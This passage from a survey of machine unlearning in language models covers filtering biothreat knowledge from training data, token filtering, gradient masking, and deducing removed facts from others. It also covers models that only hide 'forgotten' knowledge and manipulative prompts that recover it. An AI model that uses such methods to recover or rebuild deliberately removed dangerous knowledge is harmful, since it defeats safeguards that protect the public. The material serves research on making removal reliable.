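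Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 more questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, which suggests that they lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a given topic, reduced this ability and also worked in combination with filtering. No combination of methods held up when the models were both trained further and given abstracts. If removal is meant to deny people information, giving the model a search tool may defeat that purpose, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that those people could also search for themselves. A developer could use the models' ability to work with supplied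 information by giving only approved researchers access to a database of the missing material.

### Why filtering by topic reaches further

Filtering by topic can remove far more documents than deleting by source. The filter removed 8.42% of web documents, or about 34.5 million, while Li and colleagues' collection of threat-related papers has 24,453. An operator who deleted only those papers would leave most of the textbooks, news reports, lecture notes and other papers that discuss the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a model with only those papers removed, so nobody knows exactly how much of this knowledge it would have retained. The results on well-documented facts suggest that it would have retained a good deal.

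In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the filter tries to remove *D*_b, all the examples of a concept, whereas a deletion request supplies only *D*_f. In a test that included web documents, the filter's list of terms caught about 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The rest were harmless documents that used the same vocabulary, and no author had asked for their removal.

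Catching 98% of the documents may be enough for WMDP, because its facts are much more obscure than a country's capital. If 20 documents mention a detail about a virus, the filter will probably catch them all, and if it misses one, a single document may be too little for the model to learn from. In the earlier example of a capital, the same filter would miss about 10 of the 500 documents, and a model that trained on just 10 still answered correctly half the time.

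Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from their training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful responses. Their own tests on one of these models gave similar results. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge.

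### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted topic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

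When the two methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did. This advantage was largest in the biggest models. Token filtering with placeholders left the 1.8-billion-parameter model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. When answering common health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

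Prediction error slightly overstates the effect of having the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, because this training directly targets prediction error itself. The exam and health questions are therefore better evidence. Rathi and Radford also found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered ones. This is surprising, since a model might need to know something about a subject to recognize questions about it.

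Token filtering still requires labels, and some will be wrong. Rathi and Radford compensate for a poor classifier by making it flag tokens more readily, so that it misses less medical text but discards more of everything else. With enough training computation, even low-quality classifiers could then be highly effective. Rathi and Radford also trained a good token classifier from rough initial labels, which didn't work for document classifiers.

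### Confining a topic to removable parameters

A filter can't do anything about the documents it misses, which the model learns from as it would from any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to contain the effect of these documents. Their method, called selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted topic and erases that part after training. It divides the training data into three groups:

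- When the labels confidently assign an example to the unwanted topic, training updates only the reserved parameters.
- When the labels confidently assign it to other topics, training switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- When an example has no confident label, training proceeds normally and can update everything.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. A copy made before this step still has the knowledge, so one training run can produce a restricted model for the public and a full one for approved users.

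Once labeled examples have trained the reserved parameters on an unwanted topic, unlabeled examples of that topic mostly update those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the size of the updates. The method relies on this effect, so not every unwanted document has to be labeled.

One test of this method used a model of 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no labels. With a data filter, the model would have learned from all of this unlabeled text. Erasing the reserved parameters left the model knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. In tests on models from 8 to 64 million parameters, this percentage was lower for the larger models.

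A second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labeled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method removed more biology than either filter at any given level of performance on other topics. It also kept some knowledge of the related sciences that the strict filter lost. However, training was about 5% to 6% less efficient.

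To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they trained the models on biology again until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens with their method or the strict filter, and 85 million with the weak filter. A model that had unlearned biology after training, with the method Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, needed only 13 million. The new method's early advantage may come partly from its slightly weaker general performance, since its later recovery resembled that of a filtered model with similar general performance.

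This is knowledge removal without data removal. The model trains on every biology article, and nobody has proved that erasing the reserved parameters eliminates an article's influence on the remaining ones. A person who had withdrawn an article would have no certificate that its influence was gone, even if the model could no longer answer any questions about biology.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how well filtering will work in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because research on data poisoning suggests that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behavior stays about the same as models grow. But attackers design those documents to have a strong effect, and an ordinary medical page that a filter misses may have a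 much weaker one.

### What small models and proxy questions leave open

All of these models are small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs soon after the unfiltered version reached 50% on WMDP's full set of biology questions. The unfiltered version finished at 53%, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that trained on far more data. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains, and a model that can barely answer the questions even without filtering is a poor test of that. The models in the other two filtering studies were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, so those studies used medicine, Spanish and general biology instead.

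WMDP's questions are also limited because they test facts related to biological threats, whereas real misuse would also require planning, practical judgment and laboratory skill. A model with a low score might therefore still be able to help with such work. A higher score doesn't always reflect knowledge, either. When O'Brien and colleagues added thousands of papers rewritten with false biology to the training data, hoping to make the model worse at the questions, its scores went up in several tests. They suspect that the model became more familiar with the vocabulary and better at spotting plausible answers.

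Shilov and colleagues mostly measured how well their models predict text. They checked that the higher error was spread over many biology words rather than caused by a few extreme cases, but they didn't test whether the models could answer questions or complete tasks.

### When retraining is the right reference

A retrained model is a sound reference for knowledge removal if the forget set contains every source of the knowledge, including paraphrases and near-duplicates, and the model can't infer it from the remaining data. Knowledge about the 12 professors who appear only in DUSK's deleted document comes close to meeting these conditions.

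The conditions fail for DUSK's 60 shared professors and for a license with many slightly different copies. They can fail even for invented people, as TOFU's reference model shows. Researchers can check by testing the retrained model on the questions before using it as a target. If it does much better than a model with no knowledge of the subject, it is the wrong target for knowledge removal.

For a broad topic, a model trained on filtered data is the better reference. Its value depends on how well the filter worked, so researchers also need evidence that is independent of the filter, such as scores close to random guessing and slow relearning. O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers can apply a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered model, which has the same size and design but never trained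 on most of the material.

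## Experiments on rebuilding removed knowledge from what remains

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to infer it from other facts it kept, or from missing information that a user supplies in the prompt. This doesn't conflict with the goal of data removal, because a model retrained without the forget set could do the same. If the goal is knowledge removal, however, either route can undo the result.

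### A deleted fact that follows from two others

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied deduction with invented families. Suppose somebody wants a model to forget that Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can deduce the third with the rule

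(*X*, husband, *Z*) ∧ (*Y*, father, *Z*) → (*X*, child, *Y*)

Let *K* be the facts the model knows, *R* the rules, and *U* the facts that a method removes when someone asks it to remove the fact *k*. The *deductive closure* Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as often as necessary. The method has achieved *deep unlearning* of *k* if

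*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

If the method removes *k* but leaves it deducible, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

There is often more than one way to unlearn a fact deeply. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, which alone implies the target. The operator then has to remove the target, the fact about Wyatt's mother, and either Camila's marriage or the name of Wyatt's father. This choice gives two *minimal deep unlearning sets* of three facts each. If the operator leaves any fact in the chosen set in place, the remaining facts still imply the target.

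Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. They also measure accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model retains. A method that removes the target and the marriage but leaves the fact about Wyatt's mother has a recall of two-thirds. By these definitions, the target can still be deduced at any recall below 1, so a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard.

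Researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing some relationships from others. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Deep unlearning means removing a fact along with enough others that it can't be deduced from what remains, and for some of the relationships this required removing more than ten facts.

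Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little other damage. But no method reached an average of 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with an average accuracy of 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. At that accuracy, the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts in order to remove one. It lost other family relationships more often than biographical facts. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method mostly failed to reach a recall of 0.8 at any setting.

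These scores measure what somebody could deduce from the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself makes the deduction.

### Facts that make another fact likely

Outside invented families, one fact often makes another likely without strictly implying it. If a person oversees a company's operations and signs its executive decisions, that person is probably its chief executive. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how much such evidence remains after unlearning. They chose 200 facts from a large database derived mainly from Wikipedia and tried to remove them from a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

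For each fact targeted for removal, the researchers asked the unlearned model about related facts up to three steps away and kept those it confirmed with enough confidence. They gave this list to a second language model, told it to use nothing else, and had it rate from 0 to 5 how confidently the target could be inferred. In one case, the unlearned model no longer confidently confirmed that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns Brookfield Place. The second model inferred the missing fact. This inference is an educated guess, since a firm can be known for work with a client without having designed everything the client owns.

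Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, method and settings. In most of them, the measured effect of unlearning was at least 20% smaller when the judge could use related facts. Many of the largest relative drops started from scores near zero, such as a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 on a scale where 1 is complete success. In the 12 combinations that scored above 0.6 on direct questions, the drop was between 2% and 31%. In ten of those, however, the method had also changed more than a fifth of the model's answers about nearby facts. Methods that preserve nearby facts also tend to preserve the evidence for the removed fact.

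### Cutting the chains that support a fact

An operator can at least choose carefully which related facts to remove along with the target. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Their method searches for such chains of facts by asking the model about Ron, then about the people and things it mentions, until it reaches Ginny. The method also looks for names in the model's internal activations that don't appear in its answers. A second language model discards chains that don't support the target fact.

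The method then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. If the model were 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% confident that he is Ginny's, the method would remove the second fact. It would have to remove another fact to break a chain through their mother, Molly.

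The table gives the results of removing 100 Harry Potter facts with gradient ascent. The first score for each model measures how much the chains weakened, where 1 means every chain is broken. The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B: chains | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby answers | Gemma 4 31B: chains | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
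| Targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% |

Removing all the supporting facts ruined the Gemma model, which then scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut lowered its reasoning score only from 0.81 to 0.70, but many of the chains survived. On Qwen, the minimum cut did almost as much damage as removing all the supporting facts.

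The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 facts, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains for the additional facts. A field such as virology contains far more than 200 facts, and nobody has a complete map of how they support one another.

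### Whether well-connected facts leak more

If supporting facts help a model recover a removed fact, well-connected facts might be the hardest to remove. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested this with questions about Harry Potter and United States senators. They mapped which people and things the source texts mention together, then gave each question an entanglement score. The score is higher if the question names more entities and if those entities are close to the central ones on the map.

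Before unlearning, four models answered the high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, from 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other answers, they were negative, from −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many others on the removal list, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly. Entanglement therefore predicts leakage only if the unlearning method is known, and even then weakly, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation.

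To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote questions to name more or fewer entities. In models unlearned with Eldan and Russinovich's method, adding names raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69%. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, it lowered the share from 13% to 4%. These changes match the signs of the correlations, but they don't isolate how the model stores a fact, because replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill also gives the model a better clue. Before the rewriting, the gradient-ascent models also answered 37% of the high-scoring questions in this experiment correctly, against 13% of the low-scoring ones, which is the reverse of what the negative correlation predicts.

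### Hints scattered through the training data

In the experiments described so far, the model had learned each supporting fact directly. But filtering out every document that states a dangerous fact may still leave hints about it in documents that look harmless. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that language models can infer an unstated fact from hints scattered across training examples.

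Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between named cities and five cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometers. No example gave a coded city's real name, and every named city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the coded city it was paired with. The models trained on about 5,000 examples for each coded city. When asked which city a code stood for, they gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the models didn't write out any reasoning.

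Four other tasks gave similar results. Models trained on individual input-output pairs from a function could often write its definition, such as *x* + 14. Models trained on individual coin tosses assigned different probabilities to the bias of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time and one that landed heads 80% of the time, though a single toss is almost no evidence of which coin it came from.

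The hints were unusually good because thousands of examples concerned the same few puzzles. Hints about a real secret would be rare and mixed with irrelevant text. The models also struggled with more complicated functions, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models of the time could piece together dangerous knowledge this way. The models already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new name with it, whereas after filtering, a model would have to reconstruct the missing finding.

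Later experiments have found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of risky choices could describe themselves as risky without being told that they were. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behavior. These experiments make it more plausible that a model could rebuild filtered knowledge by inference, but they don't test models that have had a real body of knowledge removed.

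### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

A user can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use this to argue against unlearning in *UnUnlearning*. They call basic pieces of knowledge axioms and combinations of them theorems. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The operator then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, leaving a model identical to one that never trained on tigers.

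After a model has unlearned what a tiger is, a user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The model still knows these words, so it can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the operator would also have to remove "big" or "striped", which would damage what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*. It works even after exact unlearning, because it relies on the model's ability to learn from context and on knowledge the model still has. They conclude that developers who want to prevent a particular use must also filter prompts and answers, though they expect filters to have limits too. Their argument doesn't concern privacy requests.

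They ran no experiments, but others have found some evidence. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

A more extreme case is talkie, a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). The training texts predate Python and every other modern programming language. But the developers' own account, *Introducing talkie*, reports that models trained on pre-1931 text solved some Python problems after seeing a few example functions in the prompt.

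### How much the user has to supply

The argument's strength depends on how much of the answer the user must already have. In one of the Python problems, the model had to write a decoding function for a simple cipher. The prompt included the encoding function, and the correct solution was almost the same, with a plus sign changed to a minus. The user had supplied nearly all of the answer, so the model only had to add a small step, which it got right.

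The model can't supply any part of the woman's phone number, so a user who wants it repeated has to type in all ten digits. The same is true of a long passage from a novel, if the model can't get its exact wording from anywhere else. Ununlearning poses no threat in these cases, because anyone who could do it would already have what the operator removed.

The tiger example is at the other extreme, since five or six words bring back the whole concept. Know-how about pathogens probably lies in between. A user who has found one crucial paper can paste it into the prompt, and a model with good general knowledge of biology might explain it, adapt it or help with a failed experiment. A user who doesn't know which paper matters can't do this without a search tool. Removal would then increase the knowledge or effort a user needs, without preventing every use. Shumailov and colleagues are right that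 unlearning can't guarantee what a model will be used for, but their argument doesn't show that the extra effort is small.

### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow from science

Whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge without the user's help depends on the kind of knowledge. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. The publication year of *The Shining* is arbitrary, so a model has to read it somewhere. The fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can work it out without having seen the pair. The paper places many scientific discoveries between the two, because existing knowledge makes some guesses more plausible than others without settling which are true.

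Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce specified regulatory activity. They tested the models on results that became available only after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and some of the proposals matched those results exactly. After an operator removes a published finding, a model may therefore still be able to guess it from earlier research, about as well as if the finding had never been published.

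These guesses come mixed with false ones. Let γ be the average probability that a plausible but unseen statement from the model is true, weighted by how often the model produces each one. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that the expected ratio of true to false statements of this kind is

γ / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.5, the user gets one false statement for every true one, and if γ = 0.01, the user gets 99. A computer may be able to check which chemical formulas or pieces of code are correct, but somebody might have to carry out the experiments to check a laboratory procedure, so knowledge that the model can technically reconstruct may still be of little use.

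Invented families are a poor guide to this kind of expertise because each fact fits in a single line, the rules connecting the facts are few and known in advance, and family trees involve no practical judgment or laboratory skill. The toy experiments could exaggerate the danger, since real evidence rarely establishes a missing fact as conclusively as two family relationships establish a third. They could also understate it, because an invented person has no connections outside the dataset, whereas a fact about a virus is connected to facts throughout biology.

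### Whether better reasoning makes it easier

In mathematics, every theorem follows from the axioms, so deep unlearning of a theorem is impossible in a model that keeps the axioms and the rules of inference. In practice, whether the model can rebuild the theorem depends on how well it reasons, and models' reasoning has improved greatly. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, while they were working on their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations that blows up in finite time. No training document contained these results. Removing a known theorem from such a model would do little to stop it from proving the theorem again.

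There is much less evidence for other kinds of knowledge. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but the models may also have differed in design and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that three of their four unlearning methods worked *better* on larger models, perhaps because those models had learned the connections between facts better. Neither comparison holds a model's knowledge fixed while changing only its ability to reason.

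In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes an experiment that could test whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge, though he intends it as a test of scientific discovery and hasn't run it. The researcher chooses a theorem or algorithm and removes it along with its *forget-closure*, which includes every statement and paraphrase of it and the intermediate results that lead to it. The model keeps a set of permitted axioms and tools and has to derive the result again, and a proof checker or hidden tests verify the answer. Running the same test with different amounts of reasoning would show how much reasoning helps.

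The difficulty is making sure that the model lacks the result at the start. Models trained on historical text have the same problem, because later documents can slip into a collection that is supposed to end earlier. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for this, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model gets an event after its cutoff right, its training data may have included text about it. In Yang's experiment, a model that produced the deleted proof might likewise have retained it from training.

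## Tests of models that were unlearned after training

A model that answers a question about a subject its developer tried to remove may have worked out the answer from other knowledge, or it may never have lost it. The second is a real possibility when the developer trained the model on everything and tried to remove the subject afterwards. Researchers have often judged such models with tests designed for data removal, which a model can pass while keeping most of the knowledge.

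### Three ways to change a trained model

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with one sign reversed:

*w* ← *w* + η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss on the forget set, so each step lowers the probability the model assigns to that set. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent without a stopping rule continues until it damages the rest of the model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats a score of about 25% on WMDP's four-option questions as ideal, since random guessing would produce the same score. Gradient ascent brought two small models close to that score, but it also substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, the test of general subjects. Many versions therefore alternate gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

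Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gradient ascent with a brake. Let *r* be the probability of a forget-set text under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. NPO multiplies the gradient ascent step for that text by

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

where β is a constant. At the start *r* is 1 and so is the factor. Suppose that β is 0.1 and each token of a 100-token passage has become about 1.6 times less likely. The whole passage is then 10²⁰ times less likely, and the factor has fallen to about 0.02. NPO therefore does less damage than gradient ascent, but it also stops pushing once the model no longer produces the text, whatever else the model has kept.

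Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes the activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. The developer picks a random direction *u* and trains part of the model to minimize

‖*h*(*x*_f) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(*x*_r) − *h*₀(*x*_r)‖²

RMU moves the activations *h* for forget-set text *x*_f towards *u*, scaled by a constant *c*, while keeping those for retain-set text *x*_r close to their original values *h*₀. Later layers receive something like noise whenever the text is about the unwanted subject. *RA²* (2026) reports that RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 27.3%. The noise can also affect answers to harmless questions. When asked in a biosecurity context which blood cells carry oxygen, the original model correctly named red blood cells, but the model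 after RMU produced a garbled sentence about people in accidents.

A developer can use any of these methods without knowing where the model stores a fact, so the methods may not erase it. The AI company Anthropic checked 23 unlearned models in November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting". Some of the models scored about 25% on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions when they had to pick a letter. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as guessing on biology questions when each answer was scored separately.

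The Anthropic researchers found that the unlearning methods hid knowledge in two ways. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and two related methods, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network before the last layers suppressed it. In other models, text about hacking disrupted internal processing, which is similar to RMU's intended effect. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked in this second way.

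*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) suggests why training might hide something instead of deleting it. For example, a small network might report whether its input has attributes A and B, and represent them as opposite directions along one internal axis. Erasing the axis would remove both. If the network has to keep reporting A, training can leave the axis intact and lower the output for B, and changing a single number can bring B back. Requiring unlearning to preserve related abilities may therefore encourage suppression, especially for a subject like dangerous virology, which has many related abilities.

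### What each test can establish

Four kinds of test are common, and each bears differently on the two goals.

| Test | What it measures | Data removal | Knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data | Relevant, if the attack works on the original model | Hardly relevant, since other documents may supply the knowledge |
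| Distance from a retrained model | How closely the model's behavior matches that of a model trained without the forget set | The most relevant, but only for the behavior measured | Relevant only if the retrained model lacks the knowledge |
| Held-out questions | Whether the model can answer new questions about the subject | Hard to interpret without a retrained model's score | A high score shows failure, but a low one may mean suppression |
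| Relearning | How much further training brings the knowledge back | Relevant if a retrained model takes the same test | The most relevant, if the training doesn't itself teach the answers |

A membership test can be useless even for checking data removal. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried a popular one on a model trained on the emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company. The test ranked a training example above an unseen one 43.6% of the time before unlearning and 42.4% afterwards, while random guessing would give 50%. Because the test hadn't detected the emails in the original model, its failure to detect them after unlearning isn't evidence that they were removed.

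Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can also expose methods that remove too much. If the deleted documents contained errors, for instance, the retrained model would probably still give the correct facts it learned elsewhere. *RESTOR* (Rezaei et al., 2025) tested whether unlearned models recover the knowledge they had before training on such documents, and found that some algorithms only made the model forget.

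Held-out questions measure knowledge more directly, but the results depend heavily on their wording. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. An indirect one asks the same about "the disaster of January 1986", and a reversed one asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. They worded each question in 15 ways and counted a fact as known if any answer revealed it. The table shows the share of facts still known after unlearning with training questions adapted from an earlier benchmark.

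| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

RMU looks almost perfect when judged by direct questions alone. The figures for reversed questions probably overstate what the models knew, since there were only a handful of space shuttles to guess from and one correct guess in 15 was enough to count. The results for indirect questions are harder to explain by guessing. Gradient ascent did better on all of them, but it left the model knowing none of the other facts about the Challenger that the researchers tested, down from 44%.

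Better training questions made some algorithms much more effective. When Peleg and colleagues used their own set, which includes reversed questions and many related facts to keep, the share of facts that any question revealed fell to 12% for NPO and 4% for gradient ascent, but stayed at 100% for RMU. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Neither set of training questions included the indirect questions.

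### Text derived from the forget set

People who write test questions have to guess which knowledge might remain after unlearning. In *The Erasure Illusion*, published in December 2025, Jia and colleagues automated the search for it. In a pilot experiment, they first trained a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them. They then used NPO to remove one novel and applied a membership test to that novel's fan fiction. The further a sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared to be, even though all of the fan fiction was derived from the novel.

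Fan fiction doesn't exist for every forget set, so they generated something similar:

1. They trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set. Any other text that becomes more likely as a result is text that the model can partly learn from the forget set.
2. They wrote new sentences and rephrased them repeatedly, favoring wording that the copy found likely and moving each sentence's internal representation away from the forget set.
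3. They kept a sentence if it was reasonably fluent, if its gain in likelihood was larger than that of at least a quarter of the forget set, and if it was about 1.5 times as far from its nearest neighbors in the forget set as forget-set sentences usually are from theirs.

Each test ended up with 100 sentences, most of them recognizably on the same subject. In one check that grouped sentences by topic, 90% of the derived sentences for the novel fell into groups dominated by the novel, although the retain set was much larger.

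Jia and colleagues then unlearned each of three datasets (a novel, a set of toxic comments and the WMDP biology papers) from each of three models, once with NPO and once with RMU. They scored the 18 resulting models with seven common measures, including three membership tests, the likelihood of the text, and whether an earlier layer could still predict it. They argue that a measure that tracks the removal of knowledge should give similar scores to the forget set and to text derived from it. They counted a disagreement when the average scores for the two differed by more than half a standard deviation.

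The measures disagreed in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%). In 68 of those 77, the derived text looked less forgotten than the forget set. Disagreement was most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by the biology papers (22 of 42) and the toxic comments (17 of 42). On the biology papers, one of the membership tests made the derived text look more forgotten than the forget set for every model and method, so it would have led an auditor to the opposite conclusion.

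This is good evidence that the measures are unreliable for judging knowledge removal, and weaker evidence about how much knowledge the models kept. Jia and colleagues chose sentences far from the forget set, and the disagreement grew with the distance they required. They also chose sentences that the original model already rated as fairly likely, and a model never trained on the novel might rate them as likely too. They didn't train such a model for comparison because of the cost. They also say that checking the removal of exact records, such as phone numbers, doesn't require derived text.

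### High scores and recoverable facts

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, studied the same problem. Microsoft publicized it in late November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors, then used unlearning methods to remove two of them, who are the subject of 40 questions in the benchmark. Most of the methods scored high on TOFU's forget quality, which measures similarity to a retrained model. The researchers then asked for the same facts with eight kinds of manipulative prompt. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and an answer above 0.2 counted as a recovery. SimNPO and AltPO are variants of NPO.

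| Method | Forget quality | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The highest possible forget quality is 1, so SimNPO looks nearly indistinguishable from retraining. But with 40 questions, the statistical test behind the score can easily miss a difference, and it doesn't use the answers the model writes. On larger forget sets of 200 and 400 questions, NPO and its two variants still scored above 0.92, but Gupta and colleagues didn't measure recovery on those sets.

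The recovery rates also have weaknesses. The judge gave a score of 0.739 to an answer that listed an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. One of the researchers checked ten answers by hand and found the judge's verdict correct for seven. Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a retrained model. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that such a model can guess some of TOFU's facts. The study's main example of a recovered fact, that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, may be guessable from his name.

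But guessing can't explain every answer. After NPO, the model described how another author's parents had influenced his work in 27 words that matched the training text exactly. A retrained model would have practically no chance of doing that. The study is therefore evidence that data removal failed too, despite scores meant to measure similarity to a retrained model.

The rates depended heavily on how the researchers asked, ranging from 45% for one combination of method and prompt to 95% for another. Plain questions in seven other languages revealed the facts in only 2.95% of cases. However, this figure is based on a different measure, the overlap in wording with a reference answer, which might miss a correct answer in another script.

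### The logic of relearning tests

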